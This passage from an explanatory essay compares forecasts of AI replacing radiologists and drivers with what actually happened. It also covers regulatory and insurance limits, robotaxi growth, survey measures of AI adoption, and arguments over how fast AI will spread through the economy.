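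He was partly right about image analysis. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 there were about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

The advice to stop training radiologists was bad. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, while an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the growth at about 10% over the past ten years. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, the US would now be missing about five years' worth of new ones. At roughly 1,000 a year, that is 5,000 doctors,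 more than a tenth of the country's radiologists.

### Technology, rules and the rest of the job

Some obstacles are technical. Most radiology models look for one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's scans. A model can also lack context a person would have. One radiologist described software that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

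Under current legal and insurance rules, even a perfect model could not replace American radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. In April 2026 it refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from review before sale, as AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

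Europe has gone a little further. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that it had received certification for a system that can report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026).

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The share may be higher today, since many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans.

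Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, within a year its radiologists were 98% more productive at reading CT scans. But Americans' use of imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa notes that no radiologists lost their jobs in the switch to digital.

AI has so far done little to change radiologists' workload in British hospitals. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that 75% of radiology departments used AI. Of those using it to help interpret images, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. One radiologist complained that the AI often misread stroke scans, so they had to check its readings and explain the errors in the report. The country is still 32% short of the senior radiologists it needs.

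*AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that iKang, a Chinese company with more than 150 health-check centres, cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 by introducing AI and reorganising the work. It still reads about eight million images a year. Most of its centres used to have two or three radiologists. iKang began testing AI in 2021 and introduced it everywhere in 2025. The software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist at one of 16 regional centres then reads the whole scan.

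iKang estimates that AI halved the time needed to read scans, which would reduce the number of radiologists needed to about 200. Pooling the work and paying bonuses for extra readings probably account for the rest of the reduction. The company was unusually well placed to make the cuts because its radiologists mainly read scans, and the number of scans depends on how many check-ups employers buy.

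Hospitals sometimes adopt software before it works well, so wide use of a technology doesn't prove that it works. The FDA approved an early computer aid for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare later paid radiologists $7 extra to use it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 43 clinics found that the seven with the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

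### Self-driving cars

In March 2018 Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it would build up to 20,000 electric cars for Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It said they would serve "a potential one million trips per day". Fortune (2018) reported that the cars would join Waymo's fleet from 2020, so the forecast was for about 2022.

In 2026, Waymo was still well short of the million rides a day forecast for 2022. In September it gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California, its best month there, according to state regulator data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The title of *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) suggests about 133,000 rides a day nationally, or 13% of the forecast. If rides doubled every year from there, Waymo would reach a million a day in about 2029, seven years late.

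Other companies' forecasts missed by more. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that most of the company's rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Ford promised robotaxis without steering wheels, and Gizmodo lists both forecasts among the failures. The Ringer (2019) reported Elon Musk's prediction that in 2020 Tesla would have a million cars with self-driving hardware on the road, reliable enough to need no attention from the driver, but Tesla's drivers still had to watch the road that year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of forecasts that car executives have made since 2017, and Cognitive World's *The Future of Self-Driving Cars and Robotaxis* says none of them had come true by 2024. These forecasts looked only a few years ahead, which should have made them easier to get right than most of the older ones.

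A forecast that driverless taxis would merely exist by 2020 would have been right, because Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix that October. By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). That number depends on when a city starts to count. Compton includes San Diego and Tampa from the day Waymo began admitting people who had signed up, six weeks before Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone there could hail a ride.

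Technical limits held back robotaxis more than they did radiology AI. A radiologist can overrule a bad reading, but a driverless car has to handle every rare situation itself or stop and get help. Cognitive World notes that all the American robotaxi services used remote staff who could intervene.

Regulators slowed some companies too, but often because of technical failures. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year.

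Robotaxis also have costs that software does not. A company has to buy, charge, clean and park every car, and nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California are without a passenger. But passengers hardly have to change their habits, since they call a robotaxi much as they would any other taxi. That may be why the service is now growing quickly where it is allowed, while radiology departments with AI work much as they did before.

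### How many people use AI?

Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. According to Issue Number One (2026), around 30% of US radiologists used AI in their routine clinical work in 2025. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% used it at all. Among all American physicians, 81% used AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to a survey in AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. But the most common uses were summarising research and writing up notes, so this figure is a poor guide to whether physicians or AI make the diagnosis.

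Official estimates of how many firms use AI also depend on how the survey defines use. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the share saying yes rose from about 10% to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, counts a firm with at least ten employees as a user if it uses at least one AI technology.

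*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) asked Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they used generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft, 2026) instead estimated use from activity that Microsoft could measure on people's devices.

| Source | Who or what | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
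| Census Bureau | US firms, any business function | Late 2025 | About 17% |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees | 2025 | 20% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Americans aged 18 to 64, by their own account | August 2025 | 55% |
| Microsoft | Working-age Americans, estimated from device data | Second half of 2025 | 28% |

The last two figures cover the same country at about the same time, yet one is almost twice the other. Microsoft probably misses some use, and a survey includes people who open a chatbot only occasionally. All four figures are about a year old and are probably too low for December 2026.

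AI use also varies widely around the average. In Eurostat's survey, 55% of large firms used AI, compared with 17% of small ones. The share of all firms using AI was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania, although firms in both countries could buy the same products.

AI use varies even more between kinds of work. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...", October 2026). That same month, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI, with a ban in New York City's elementary and middle schools and a moratorium for all students in Los Angeles (Education Week, "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything", September 2026).

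Anthropic is an extreme case, because it makes the tool and has staff who know how to use it. The 90% is also only a share of code, and engineers still direct and review the work. Part of the worry behind the schools' decision is that AI can do homework, and that students who let it will learn less.

Evidence about jobs is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reports in "1m+ missing jobs" (November 2026) that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

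The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. The fall began less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms made much use of it and interest rates had just risen sharply. The 1.5 million figure is also based on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. AI may well explain some of the gap, particularly in the later years, but the total can't show how much.

### Will it take decades?

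The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity and computers did. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, individual people or firms deciding to use them, and their use spreading through society. Rapid progress in inventing methods does not necessarily make the products spread faster.

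Narayanan and Kapoor see two main reasons for the slow adoption of AI. In high-risk work such as medicine, people adopt it slowly because mistakes can do serious harm and are hard to foresee. For example, a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. In other work, organisations have to change their jobs, training and procedures before they gain much, as factory owners did with electric motors. Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they expect its eventual effects to be very large.

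One reply is that AI doesn't need new equipment in every home and office. Anyone with a phone or a laptop could use ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it, while a buyer of the first IBM personal computer in 1981 had to pay at least $1,565. Bick, Blandin and Deming's comparison supports this:

| Technology | Starting point | Share of Americans using it three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | About 20% |
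| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | About 30% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 55% |

The starting dates are debatable. Hobbyists bought personal computers in the 1970s and universities used the internet in the 1980s, so earlier starting dates would make the adoption of both look even slower. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons leave out how much a computer cost and how many hours people spend using each technology. The objection about cost is weak, because a low price is a real reason to expect faster adoption. The objection about hours is stronger. They cite an estimate that American workers used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours in 2024.

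Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that the share of working hours in which people use AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If the share is following a logistic curve, it is growing at a rate of about 0.46 a year, nearly four times the rate for electric motors in factories. AI would then be in use for half of all working hours by about 2031, nine years after ChatGPT's release. But two surveys nine months apart can't establish a growth rate, and the curve assumes that people will eventually use AI in every hour of work, which seems unlikely. The share also doesn't measure whether jobs have been reorganised around AI.

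A second reply is that AI can do some of the work of adoption itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new employee, with little need to redesign its procedures. He thought many companies would skip the weaker systems because they took effort to integrate, and that AI's economic effects could therefore arrive quite suddenly.

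Programming comes closest to what he described. Coding agents take instructions in ordinary English and work with the files and tools that programmers already use. A computer can run the code to check much of it, and nobody needs a licence to write it. Even so, engineers at Anthropic have changed how they work and now spend more of their time directing and reviewing.

Neither reply helps much with radiology in the United States. Hospitals already have the computers and the digital scans, and AI could help prepare the evidence that regulators want. But AI can't sign the final reading, and Medicare will not pay for a scan until a physician signs it.
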